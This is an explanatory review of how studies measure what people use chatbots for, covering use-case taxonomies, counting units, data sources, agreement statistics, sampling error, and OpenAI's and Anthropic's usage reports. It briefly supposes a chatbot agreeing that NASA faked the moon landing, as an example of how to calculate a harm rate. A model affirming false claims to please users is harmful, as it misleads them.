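# What people use general-purpose chatbots for: the evidence from logs, shared conversations, surveys and public threads

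## What studies of chatbot use count and where their data come from

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that responds in ordinary language to typed messages on almost any subject. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from xAI. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Companies built earlier chatbots for one job, such as customer service. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) calls the newer systems open-ended because people use the same one for writing, programming, translation, advice and emotional reflection. A bank that installs a customer-service bot knows roughly what people will ask it, but OpenAI has to look at the messages to find out what people ask ChatGPT.

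OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, gives 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that its Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the past year's gain at 350 million. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app once every three weeks and a weekly count misses most of them. Many people also use both products, so adding the totals would count them twice.

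Studies of chatbot use count prompts or conversations. A prompt is a message that a user sends to a chatbot, and a conversation is one session of prompts and replies, usually a single page in the app. Researchers sort these into a use-case taxonomy, a fixed list of categories for what the user is trying to do, and report each category's prevalence, meaning its share of the total.

### Subject, task and manner

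Researchers can record at least three things about a prompt: its subject, the task the user requests, and how the user engages with the chatbot. These vary independently. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of a request to summarise an immigration form, a question about a court ruling and a partisan remark about an election. All three are about politics, but the first user wants a document processed, the second wants an explanation and the third is stating an opinion.

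To classify the manner of use, many studies borrow a three-way split from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, the main study of OpenAI's own records. Asking means seeking information or advice, Doing means requesting a task, and Expressing covers everything else. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different paper with the same main title), use "purpose" for whether a conversation concerns work, coursework or personal life, while Zu uses the word for the task. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also narrow Expressing to sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and put whatever fits none of the three in a separate category. Two studies can therefore report different shares of Expressing even if people typed the same things.

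Suppose, for example, that a user writes, "My uncle keeps saying NASA faked the moon landing. Did it? Help me write back to him."

The subject could be space history, a conspiracy theory or possibly a family quarrel. The user wants the claim checked and a reply drafted, so the request is both Asking and Doing. Most taxonomies allow only one label per item. OpenAI's taxonomy, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, has 24 categories, but none for checking claims or for conspiracy theories. A coder (a person, or a language model following written instructions) has to pick the closest category, and several choices are defensible.

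| What the coder goes by | Where the prompt lands | What the total then hides |
|---|---|---|
| The question, under OpenAI's categories | "Specific Info", part of Seeking Information | The user is testing somebody's claim |
| The request for a reply, under OpenAI's categories | "Personal Writing or Communication" or "Argument or Summary Generation", both part of Writing | The user was unsure of the facts |
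| The wish to know whether a claim is true | Fact-checking | The user wants something to send |
| The dispute with the uncle | Argument support | The user has not yet settled on a side |
| The subject | Conspiracy talk | The user may not believe the theory at all |

Coders using Zu's scheme must also decide whether a prompt is political, because the scheme covers only political material. Zu counts a prompt as political if it engages with real-world public power or with governing. A coder might count an accusation against a government space agency as political, or might class it as science and drop it from the study. If the coder counts it as political and classifies it by the question asked, it goes under information seeking, which in Zu's coarse taxonomy also includes fact-checking.

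A researcher could give one prompt several labels, in which case the shares add up to more than 100%. This would count the second request but would not identify the motive. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) classifies only what the user observably asks for, because very different motives can lie behind the same action. It treats topic, emotional tone and possible harm as further layers for other researchers to add. The restriction is sensible, since a nephew who wants to calm a family argument and one who half believes his uncle could type the same words.

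Readers can mistake a missing category for a missing behaviour. If a company's chart has no line for conspiracy theories, for example, readers can infer very little about how often people bring such theories to the chatbot.

### Prompts, conversations and users

Even if every prompt is labeled correctly, a topic's share of chatbot use depends on whether the researcher counts prompts, conversations or users. In a hypothetical week, one user has a single conversation of 20 prompts, 8 about the moon landing and 12 about dinner. Another has 15 conversations of one prompt each, all about homework. A third sends 5 prompts over 4 conversations, all about work emails. The moon landing then accounts for 20% of prompts (8 of 40). It accounts for 5% of conversations (1 of 20) if one matching prompt is enough to label a conversation, but none if the label depends on the majority of prompts. One of the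 three users raised the topic.

Studies differ in whether they classify single prompts or whole conversations. Chatterji and colleagues classify single prompts, but their classifying model can read up to ten earlier messages, because a prompt such as "make it shorter" means little alone. They don't classify whole conversations because some people use one long thread for many subjects. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella give each conversation one topic, judged from its first five exchanges to limit the cost. They also label every prompt as Asking, Doing or Expressing, and give the conversation the majority label. Zu labels every prompt for political content and counts a conversation as political if at least one of its prompts is.

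If the question about the uncle came seventh in a conversation that began with homework, Chatterji and colleagues' method would count it as one prompt among many. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's topic label would not reflect it, because the question comes after the fifth exchange. A rule like Zu's, applied to conspiracy theories, would classify the entire conversation as being about conspiracy theories.

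Zu's rule also makes longer conversations more likely to count as political. If every prompt had the same independent chance *p* of being political, a conversation of *n* prompts would count as political with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with *n*. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free research site, Zu found political content in 2.6% of conversations with one prompt and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. With *p* = 2.6% and *n* = 11, the formula gives about 25%. The formula overshoots because real conversations tend to stay on one subject, so it is not a forecast. Zu takes the rise as a sign that political questions need back-and-forth, but the counting rule alone could produce a rise that large.

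Counting conversations also gives heavy users more weight than light ones. The 1,252 people in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study averaged 162 conversations each, but the median was 60, and a quarter of them had 15 or fewer. That quarter supplied at most about 2% of the 202,590 conversations. Percentages of conversations in such data therefore mostly describe the habits of frequent users. They may suit a researcher studying the load on a system, but they are a poor guide to what a typical person does.

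The share of users who have done something depends on the length of the period studied. Someone who asks about a conspiracy theory once a year is counted in the yearly figure but in only one of the weekly figures. On the same chatbot, a third of users can have done something that makes up only one in a hundred conversations.

### Five sources of evidence

Company logs are the records that a chatbot's operator keeps. They can in principle include anyone who uses the product, so Chatterji and colleagues could use a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, though only from the consumer product. Studies based on these logs are hard for outsiders to check. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella object that the operators choose the categories, infer users' demographics (from names, for example) and publish only summary statistics, which outsiders cannot re-analyse. An outside researcher cannot examine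 the Seeking Information category to see how much of it is fact-checking.

Released and shared conversations have the opposite strengths. Studies often use three public collections, which anyone can download and relabel. WildChat contains conversations that people agreed to have recorded in exchange for free access to a chatbot. LMSYS-Chat comes from a free site for trying out and comparing models. ShareChat consists of conversations that users made public through share links. People who seek out research or model-comparison sites are probably more technical than most users, and people who publish a conversation have usually found something in it worth showing. Zu found political content more than five times as often in ShareChat as in WildChat, and warns against treating either rate as an estimate for all users.

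Data donation means that users export their own chat history and give it to researchers. The exports cover months or years of everyday use of the ordinary product, and researchers can ask donors their age and gender instead of guessing. But only people willing to share their history take part, and they can delete conversations before exporting. The deleted conversations are unlikely to be a random selection. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Two thirds of the donors were men, and many were students. A script on each donor's own machine removed names and contact details before the upload. Another team can check a donation study by recruiting its own donors, but it can re-analyse the original conversations only as far as the first team's consent terms and release policy allow.

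Surveys ask people what they do. A well-drawn sample includes people who never use a chatbot and covers every product at once, which no log can do. The answers depend on memory, candour and the wording of the question. The nephew with the moon-landing prompt might say no if an interviewer asked whether he uses AI for fact-checking, because he thought of it as dealing with his uncle. Other researchers can ask a new sample the same question, but they cannot compare an answer with what the person typed.

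The remaining source is public threads on X, the social network, where users can put a question to Grok by writing @grok under a post. The exchange is visible to everyone, so outsiders can check how a researcher labelled it for as long as the post stays up. The data cover only people willing to ask in front of others, often about somebody else's post. Zu argues that a private chat offers few of the rewards of an audience, so users there mostly want an explanation or a draft. A niece who tags Grok under her uncle's post may want the answer more for other readers than for herself. The shares of different uses found on X therefore can't be assumed to hold for private chats, or the reverse.

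### Why a harmful use needs a denominator

Much of the public interest in these figures comes from worry about harm, which usually starts with individual cases. If a journalist collects fifty conversations in which a chatbot agreed that NASA faked the moon landing, they prove that this happens. Judging how bad it is requires a denominator, and there are two obvious choices. Dividing by the number of conversations in which users raised the theory shows how reliable the chatbot is when the subject comes up. Dividing by all conversations shows what share of its use the failure makes up. If the chatbot agreed in 2% of moon-landing conversations, and those were one conversation in a thousand, the failure would occur once in 50,000 conversations. Both figures would be correct, but people who quote different ones may think they disagree about the facts.

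A tiny share of messages can still be a large number. According to OpenAI figures that Zu cites, people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, when it had roughly 700 million weekly users. A use that made up 0.01% of that traffic would come to 1.8 million messages a week. The harm would depend a good deal on whether 1.8 million people sent one message each or 18,000 people sent a hundred each, and a share of messages doesn't show which.

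The numerator and denominator of a rate also have to come from the same source. Striking cases tend to come from shared links and public threads, where people post things because they are striking, while reliable totals come from company logs. Dividing one by the other gives a rate that doesn't describe any actual group of users. The logs would be the natural place to count both, but OpenAI's published categories group fact-checking and conspiracy theories under broader headings, and only the company can separate them.

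## How reading prompts by hand produces a list of use cases

The categories in a chart of chatbot use usually come from a few people who read several hundred real messages, note what each user seems to want, and group the notes. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of this work. The researchers collected 41,735 English-language exchanges from public threads on X between August and November 2025. Each exchange consisted of a post that tagged Grok and Grok's reply. They also kept the post the user was answering and the post that opened the thread, where these existed.

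### From notes to categories

The first step, called open coding, is to read a sample without preset categories and write down what each item is. Four authors did this for three weeks, reading 200 new conversations each week. At their first meeting they put their observations on digital sticky notes and sorted the notes into clusters, a technique designers call affinity diagramming. The clusters became draft categories. At the two later meetings they discussed the new conversations, added categories for whatever did not fit and revised the existing ones. They stopped at ten categories, plus "Other" for notable but unusual exchanges.

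The list depends on which prompts are read. Five of the ten categories used by Mei and colleagues concern Grok or X: debating with Grok, criticising it, praising it, asking about its nature and asking it about the platform's users. A team reading private homework chats would have had little need for them. The list also depends on the readers' judgement. Mei and colleagues separate praise of Grok from criticism but group opinions, advice and predictions together, and other readers could reasonably have merged the first two and split the other three.

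The next step is to write a codebook, which defines the categories and gives coders rules for deciding where each item belongs. Here are five of the rules, with invented posts that fit them.

| Category | Rule in the codebook | A post that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| General Information-Seeking | Asks for facts or explanations, but not to verify a claim or back an argument | "@grok how long did Apollo 11 take to get there?" |
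| Fact-Checking | Asks Grok to verify a claim | "@grok is it true that NASA faked the moon landing?" |
| Support One's Argument | Asks Grok to endorse the user's position | "@grok tell my uncle he's wrong" |
| Opinion and Advisory Use | Asks for an opinion, recommendation or prediction | "@grok will anyone land there again by 2030?" |
| Debate with Grok | Challenges Grok's reasoning or answers | "@grok you ignored the shadows in the photos" |

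Without the exclusions in the first row, a coder could file most fact-checks under information-seeking, because almost every request to check a claim is also a question about facts.

### Handing the codebook to a model

At 200 conversations a week, the team would have needed four years to read all 41,735 exchanges, so they had a language model apply the codebook instead. One author drafted the model's instructions and another reviewed them. The two then labelled the same 100 exchanges themselves and settled their differences by discussion. They tested three models on those exchanges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the agreed labels, with a Cohen's kappa of .60. After the authors reworded the instructions for categories that the model had confused, kappa rose to .70, and they had the model label the full set.

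Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, corrected for chance. Plain percentages flatter a coder when one answer is very common. If 96 messages in 100 have nothing to do with politics, a program that always answers "not political" will agree with a careful reader on 96% of them. Its kappa will be 0. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each used the labels as often as before but handed them out at random.

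In a study of political conversations, Zu compared human labels with those of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, on 3,000 messages.

| | Model: political | Model: not political | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: political | 1,188 | 99 | 1,287 |
| Human: not political | 355 | 1,358 | 1,713 |
| Total | 1,543 | 1,457 | 3,000 |

The human coders and the model agreed on 2,546 messages (1,188 + 1,358), so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.849. The coders called 42.9% of the messages political and the model 51.4%. At those rates, random labels would match on "political" 22.1% of the time (0.429 × 0.514) and on "not political" 27.7% of the time (0.571 × 0.486), so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.498. Kappa is (0.849 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or about 0.70, which means agreement was about 70% of the way from chance to perfect.

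Zu's paper also reports a kappa of 0.80 between GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 552,732 messages. But two models can misclassify a message in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people.

Unlike kappa, precision and recall distinguish between wrongly including an item and wrongly leaving one out. Precision is the share of the model's positives that are right, here 1,188 of 1,543, or 77%. Recall is the share of the true positives that the model found, 1,188 of 1,287, or 92%. Zu's classifier therefore wrongly includes items more often than it misses them. Zu accepts this because the study is meant to capture paperwork and dealings with public offices, which a narrow definition of politics would leave out.

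Mei and colleagues give one kappa for all the categories together, so we can't tell how well Gemini handled each one. They report that Gemini sometimes mistook arguments with Grok for information-seeking or fact-checking, especially when the facts were in dispute. These errors would raise the measured share of fact-checking and lower that of debate.

### Why the test's error rates do not carry over

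Zu's table also gives a false-positive rate of 20.7%. Of the 1,713 messages that people considered non-political, the model called 355 political. A rate that high cannot hold for all the conversations Zu studied. Zu's three collections contain 4.30 million conversations with an average of 1.79 user messages, or about 7.7 million messages. At 20.7%, the model would have wrongly called over 1.5 million messages political, but Zu counted only about 249,000 political messages in all. Even if all 249,000 labels were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 3%.

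The discrepancy comes from how Zu drew the 3,000 messages. A cheaper model had first screened out messages with no plausible political content, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled the rest. Zu then chose 1,000 messages from each collection based on the results of this screening and labelling.

| What the classifiers had done with the message | Messages in the test | Political, according to people |
|---|---|---|
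| Screened out at the start | 810 | 1.1% |
| Passed the screen, then rejected | 630 | 13.5% |
| Marked as needing human review | 300 | 19.3% |
| Accepted as political | 1,260 | 90.1% |

This is a sensible way to build a test, because a purely random sample of 3,000 messages would have contained only about a hundred political ones, too few to measure recall well. But it fills the test with borderline cases and leaves few of the easy ones that make up nearly all real traffic. The 300 messages marked for review are a tenth of the total but account for 230 of the 355 false positives.

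Kappa also depends on the mix of messages. If a classifier with a true recall of 92% and a true false-positive rate of 20.7% were applied to messages of which 4% were political, its precision would drop from 77% to 16%, and its kappa from 0.70 to about 0.21.

The test's favorable figures also don't carry over to the full collections. People judged nine of the 810 screened-out messages political, or 1.1%. If that rate held for the roughly seven million messages that the screen removed, the screen alone would have missed nearly 80,000 political messages, and recall would be closer to 70% than to 92%. Because this estimate rests on only nine messages, the number missed could be anywhere from about 35,000 to 150,000. Zu warns that the shares in the test do not describe the collections, and supplies reweighted figures with the study's replication files.

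### How many messages a person has to read

Another weakness of hand labeling is that it never covers many conversations. In November 2025 the Washington Post published an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link. People sorted a random 500 of them by topic, and the Post gave a margin of error of plus or minus 4.36 percentage points. That margin includes only sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the whole it came from. It doesn't account for labeling mistakes or for differences between people who share their conversations and people who don't.

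The usual 95% margin for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 50% and *n* = 500, this is 4.38 percentage points, or 4.36 after correcting for the sample being drawn from only 47,000 conversations. The published margin is therefore the worst case, and strictly applies to a topic that takes up half of all conversations.

For a rare use, the margin of error is smaller in percentage points but much larger relative to the share. A use that makes up 1% of conversations should turn up about five times in 500. If readers find five, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true figure could be a third of the estimate or more than double it. A use that makes up 0.1% has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample. To measure a 1% use to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read about 38,000 conversations.

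The Post therefore had a model classify 2,000 conversations, including the 500. If the model makes no mistakes, this narrows the margin of error for a 1% use to about 0.4 points. But a model that wrongly flags one in 100 unrelated conversations will make a 1% use look like about 2%, and a bigger sample will not correct this.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. If the model reports a share *q*, with false-positive rate *f* and recall *r*, the true share is (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). For a rare use, though, the result depends almost entirely on *f*, and a small test cannot measure *f* precisely enough. Finding no false positives in 300 unrelated conversations only rules out rates above about 1%. A test of 100 exchanges, like the one Mei and colleagues used for their categories, would contain about one example of a use that makes up 1% of exchanges.

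### A second reading for social roles

The ten categories describe what users requested. Mei and colleagues also wanted to know what part Grok played in the surrounding conversation, so they read a second sample of 1,002 exchanges. They chose these in rough proportion to the categories, from 328 information requests down to 27 questions about Grok itself, plus 18 from "Other". They used ideas from role theory in psychology, which explains behaviour by the expectations that other people and the setting place on someone. Two authors open-coded the exchanges in their full threads, noting what the user and Grok did, what the user seemed to expect, the social setting and, where they could tell, the purpose the exchange served on X.

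The authors grouped these notes into ten roles. Grok can be an Oracle who answers questions, an Advisor, a Truth Arbiter who rules on disputed claims, an Advocate who takes a user's side, or an Adversary who opposes a user. It can also be a Creative Partner, a Research Subject, a Platform Insider with knowledge of X, a Platform Guardian whom users praise for correcting falsehoods, or a Stooge whom users accuse of serving someone else's agenda.

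The authors tested the model more strictly on these labels. Two pairs of authors each coded 50 exchanges independently and reached kappas of .78 and .74. They often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or material for an argument, as with the nephew who asks about the moon landing before writing to his uncle. They used these 100 exchanges to refine the model's instructions and set another 99 aside for testing. The model reached .86 on the first set and .76 on the second. A drop is normal, because instructions adjusted to fit particular examples fit those examples best. Mei and colleagues don't mention setting any exchanges aside for the use categories. Their .70 apparently comes from the same 100 exchanges that had guided the rewording, so it may be somewhat too high.

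### One label or several

The model could give an exchange several use categories but only one role, so the category shares add up to 156% and the role shares to 100%. This rule creates large differences between the shares of similar categories and roles. Fact-checking appears in 21.7% of exchanges, while Truth Arbiter is the role in 11.2%. Opinion and advice appear in 12.8%, while Advisor is the role in 0.6%.

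Part of the gap is a real difference in meaning. A user who wants a claim checked in order to win an argument counts under Fact-Checking but may well be using Grok as an Advocate. The 0.6% figure for Advisor is harder to explain that way. Mei and colleagues attribute it to the public setting of X, where people are less inclined to confide. But they also found that one exchange in eight included a request for an opinion, a recommendation or a prediction, so the labelling probably explains some of it. The model had to choose first among neutral information-seeking, disputes, questions about the platform and "other", and a request for a restaurant tip doesn't clearly fit any of these. The 99 test exchanges could not have exposed the problem, because a role that rare would appear among them once or not at all.

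Allowing several labels per exchange also makes the shares harder to interpret. Under the codebook, General Information-Seeking excludes requests to verify a claim, but the model also assigned Fact-Checking to 16% of the exchanges in that category. These make up about 8% of all exchanges and more than a third of those labeled Fact-Checking. Some of these users may have made two requests at once, and in other cases the model may have failed to apply the exclusion. The published shares don't distinguish these two cases.

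Vague prompts are also hard to categorize. Some users tag Grok with "help me out here", or with no words at all. In the test, the model put many such posts under "Other", while the authors could usually choose a category by opening the whole thread on X. The size of "Other" therefore depends partly on how much context a coder sees. The authors created the category for notable but unusual exchanges, then extended it to ambiguous ones in their instructions to the model. "Other" ended at 2.4%, but this low share doesn't necessarily mean the remaining categories fit well, because a coder can always shrink "Other" by choosing the nearest category.

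### A taxonomy meant for any chatbot

Mei and colleagues made their list for one chatbot on one platform. Shelby and colleagues, at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a list that would work across products. Their Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions also began with open coding. In 2024, three researchers read 200 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users had shared). All three coded the same 50 to align their approach, then divided the rest. They went through another 200 together, and one of them coded 499 more, for a total of 899.

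They then searched earlier research on web search and human dialogue for kinds of request that were rare in their sample. One was the "tip of the tongue" query, in which someone half remembers a film and wants its title. Finally, they arranged everything in a hierarchy of six modes, 14 strategies and 57 request types.

| Mode | Examples of request types |
|---|---|
| Information Seeking | direct fact question, topic update |
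| Information Processing & Synthesis | summarisation, evaluative judgement |
| Procedural Guidance & Execution | how-to instructions, calculation |
| Content Creation & Transformation | creative writing, editing, translation |
| Social Interaction | banter, emotional expression |
| Meta-Conversation | assigning the chatbot a persona, asking it to try again |

Most lists leave out the last two modes, which cover the work of keeping a conversation going. That work can take up many prompts, which would otherwise be labeled "Other" or counted as part of the main task.

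Shelby and colleagues did not calculate kappa, saying they were still discovering concepts, and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked the taxonomy by applying it to 294 new conversations. One author labelled all 1,247 user messages, giving a message several labels where necessary. Every message fit the taxonomy, and no new mode or strategy emerged. The team took this as saturation, the point at which more reading stops producing new categories.

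The check is weaker than it sounds. The person who labelled the new conversations had helped build the taxonomy, and one of its 57 request types is "uninterpretable", so almost any message would fit somewhere. A sample of 294 conversations also has about a 5% chance of missing a type of request that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, and that chance rises quickly for rarer types.

None of the 57 types is fact-checking, so a researcher who used this taxonomy could not tell from the labels how often people check claims. The moon-landing prompt, for example, would probably get three labels: background information (the uncle's claim), a direct fact question and a request for practical writing.

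### A ranking drawn from Reddit

The best-known list of chatbot uses is based on what people write about their AI habits in public forums, mainly Reddit, rather than on logs or conversations. Marc Zao-Sanders, co-founder of the consultancy Filtered, ranks a hundred uses from these posts. The *2025 Top-100 Gen AI Use Case Report* (Zao-Sanders, 2025) put "Therapy / companionship" first. PolitiFact, citing the version in the Harvard Business Review, reported that people use generative AI for therapy and companionship more than for any other reason.

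In a later article, *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) calls the method social listening. He argues that anyone can do it without access to company logs, that people posting under an alias will describe intimate uses they might not admit to an interviewer, and that later comments sometimes reveal how things turned out. He also concedes that the volume of data is low, that the choice of forums biases the result and that the posts carry no demographic information. By his account, the method picks up what people feel strongly enough to write about. It is therefore useful for discovering uses but unreliable for counting them, since few people post about routine tasks such as shortening an email.

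The report gives little detail about its method. Its introduction, as quoted in New Savanna's *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025), describes a systematic analysis using much the same method as the year before. In *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, Belshaw objects that the report refers to a "rigorous, expert-driven curation of public discourse" without setting out a methodology, and that Reddit's users skew young and male. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 110 industry documents on AI use and found systematic omissions in those too.

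Without a codebook or a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether a change in the ranking comes from users or from the person sorting the posts. A Learning Day's *How people are really using Gen AI now* (2025) shows generating code rising from 47th place to 5th in a year, and healthier living from 75th to 10th. The top twenty uses account for only a little over half of the data, so the other eighty average about half a percent each. At that level, a small difference in share can move a use dozens of places, though people may also have changed their habits that much in a year.

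For the same reason, Zao-Sanders can rank therapy and companionship first even though he puts it at only about 4% of his data. OpenAI's nearest category, relationships and personal reflection, makes up 1.9% of messages, so the two sources are closer than the ranking suggests.

The order also depends on where he drew the boundaries. He put therapy and companionship, which are different things, in one entry, but gave generating code and improving code an entry each. By his own count, at least twenty of the hundred entries are about writing. If those twenty averaged more than 0.2% each, combining them into one entry would move writing above therapy and companionship, with no change to the underlying posts.

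## What the companies' own logs show

A chatbot's operator holds every message its users send and can draw a random sample, which includes the majority who never post on Reddit about how they use it. OpenAI did this for the study by Chatterji and colleagues, written with the Harvard economist David Deming and released in September 2025. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT.

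### OpenAI's study of 2025

The sampled messages date from May 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's announcement gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations, but *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI probably reported the number of messages as the number of conversations.

Nobody on the research team read the messages. One model removed names and other personal details. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each message by whether it was for work, its topic, whether it was Asking, Doing or Expressing, which standard work activity it matched, and whether the user seemed satisfied. To compare occupations, the researchers linked these labels to users' jobs inside a closed system. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, that system released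 results only for groups of at least 100 users.

The 24 topics are an adapted version of a list that OpenAI's research teams already used internally. They fall into seven groups.

| Group | Topics |
|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | how-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| Writing | editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing or communication; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction |
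| Seeking Information | specific information; products to buy; cooking and recipes |
| Technical Help | calculation; data analysis; programming |
| Multimedia | creating an image; analysing an image; other media |
| Self-Expression | games or role-play; relationships and personal reflection; chitchat, including greetings |
| Other/Unknown | questions about the model; other; unclear |

Over the whole period, Practical Guidance made up 28.3% of messages, Writing 28.1% and Seeking Information 21.3%. Tutoring or teaching alone accounted for 10.2%, which Deming estimates at more than 260 million messages a day. Programming accounted for 4.2%. In more than half of the Writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit or translate text they supplied.

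The categories for emotional use are narrower than their names suggest. UNU gives 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games and role-play. But OpenAI's instructions to the classifier put "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games, and a request for tips on reducing stress under health and fitness. Messages about therapy or companionship are therefore spread across several topics, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to calculate their total share.

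Of the messages in the sample, 49% were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Asking and Doing were level in mid-2024, but by July 2025 Asking had reached 52%. This split partly overlaps with the topic categories, since about 90% of Seeking Information messages are Asking. It is more informative for Practical Guidance, where about 70% are Asking and many of the rest are presumably requests to make something, such as a study plan.

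The largest change in ChatGPT use was the growth of messages unrelated to work, from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages still grew 3.4-fold over the year, while other messages grew eightfold. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from existing users rather than new, more casual ones.

### How far to trust the labels

Nobody could read the messages, so nobody could check their labels. The team instead tested its classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, which people could read and label by hand. *What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, a post on the Thoughtful Technologist blog, points out that the human labellers agreed poorly with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.46 on topics and 0.13 on whether the user seemed satisfied.

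A kappa of 0.13 is close to chance agreement, so findings about satisfaction based on such labels deserve little weight. The kappa of 0.46 for topics is harder to judge, but if the test conversations had about the same mix of topics as ChatGPT, two people chose the same topic for only half to three fifths of them. A classifier can't be very accurate when the people it is meant to imitate often disagree.

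OpenAI's example messages show why they disagree. "How do black holes work?" is an example of tutoring, which counts as Practical Guidance, while "What is regenerative agriculture?" is an example of specific information, which counts as Seeking Information. Both users want something explained. Questions like these are very common, and different examples would have moved several percentage points between the two categories, which are among the three largest.

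The blogger also tried the published instructions on invented messages. The classifier labelled a question about how to make an email look more professional as Asking, though the user presumably wanted a better email. It also labelled a work conversation that ended in a casual remark as unrelated to work. The second problem matters less than it seems to, because the study samples messages from all parts of a conversation, so a closing "thanks" makes only one label doubtful.

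The post also suggests that the growth of non-work use might come from biased classification rather than a change in behaviour. That is possible but unlikely, because the same classifier labelled the whole period, and a constant bias would make every month's figure too high or too low by a similar amount. To produce a rise of 20 points, the bias would have had to grow from month to month, for instance because people stopped mentioning their jobs. I trust the direction of the trend much more than the figure for any one month.

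### The figures for 2026

OpenAI now publishes a smaller version of the study, called Signals, and updates it several times a year. The first release covered 100,000 messages a month from adults on consumer plans, which gives a 20% share a margin of sampling error of about a quarter of a percentage point. The late October version, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers use through September 2026. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

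The right-hand column below comes from two 2026 articles by Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, and from Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

| | 2025 study, mid-2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking Information | 24% | about 20% |
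| Technical Help | 5% | 4.6% |
| Unrelated to work | 73% | 67.8% |

Rijo describes the 4.6% as coding help, but it presumably covers the whole Technical Help group, since the first Signals release did not list programming separately.

The two series in the table start at different levels, so the apparent recovery in work use and decline in looking things up may not be real. In the 2025 study, 47% of messages in June 2024 were for work. Signals begins a month later at 51.6%, and a real jump of that size in one month is unlikely. Southern also notes that information-seeking has risen less in Signals than in the earlier data. According to OpenAI's notes to the first release, the classifier's instructions were unchanged, so the difference probably lies in the sample or in the model that applied them. Within Signals, work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages since July 2024, and Writing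 from 34% to 21.4%.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, describes people moving from questions to finished tasks. It reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it, but this comparison doesn't show whether Doing has grown. The 2025 study found that Doing was declining. The clearest growth in the August report is in Multimedia, which reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April. Multimedia also includes questions about pictures, such as whether one is genuine.

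### Anthropic's reports and Clio

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of usage reports, sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced (Anthropic, 2026). Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. These figures cover Claude's chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not the programming agent Claude Code. Explanations and recommendations were more common in personal conversations, at 25% and 22%.

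About 35% of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, while 67.8% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. People probably do use Claude more for work, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts conversations rather than messages and puts coursework in its own category. OpenAI's classifier labels only whether a message is part of a job, so homework normally counts as non-work.

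Earlier editions of Anthropic's report each used about a week of data. The March edition, for example, covers February 5 to 12, 2026. The June edition samples continuously, so it can show how use varies by hour and date. Requests for news peak at 7 a.m. and requests for recipes at 6 p.m. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Depending on the week, a one-week sample could make tax or elections look like a major use or a negligible one.

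Anthropic finds topics with a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which *Clio* (2024) introduced as a way to study millions of conversations without staff reading them. OpenAI's classifier starts from a list and assigns each message to an entry. Clio starts with no list:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
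2. The system groups descriptions that are similar in meaning.
3. A model gives each group a name and a summary.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users.
5. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, with 1 for summaries that contain names or other direct identifiers.

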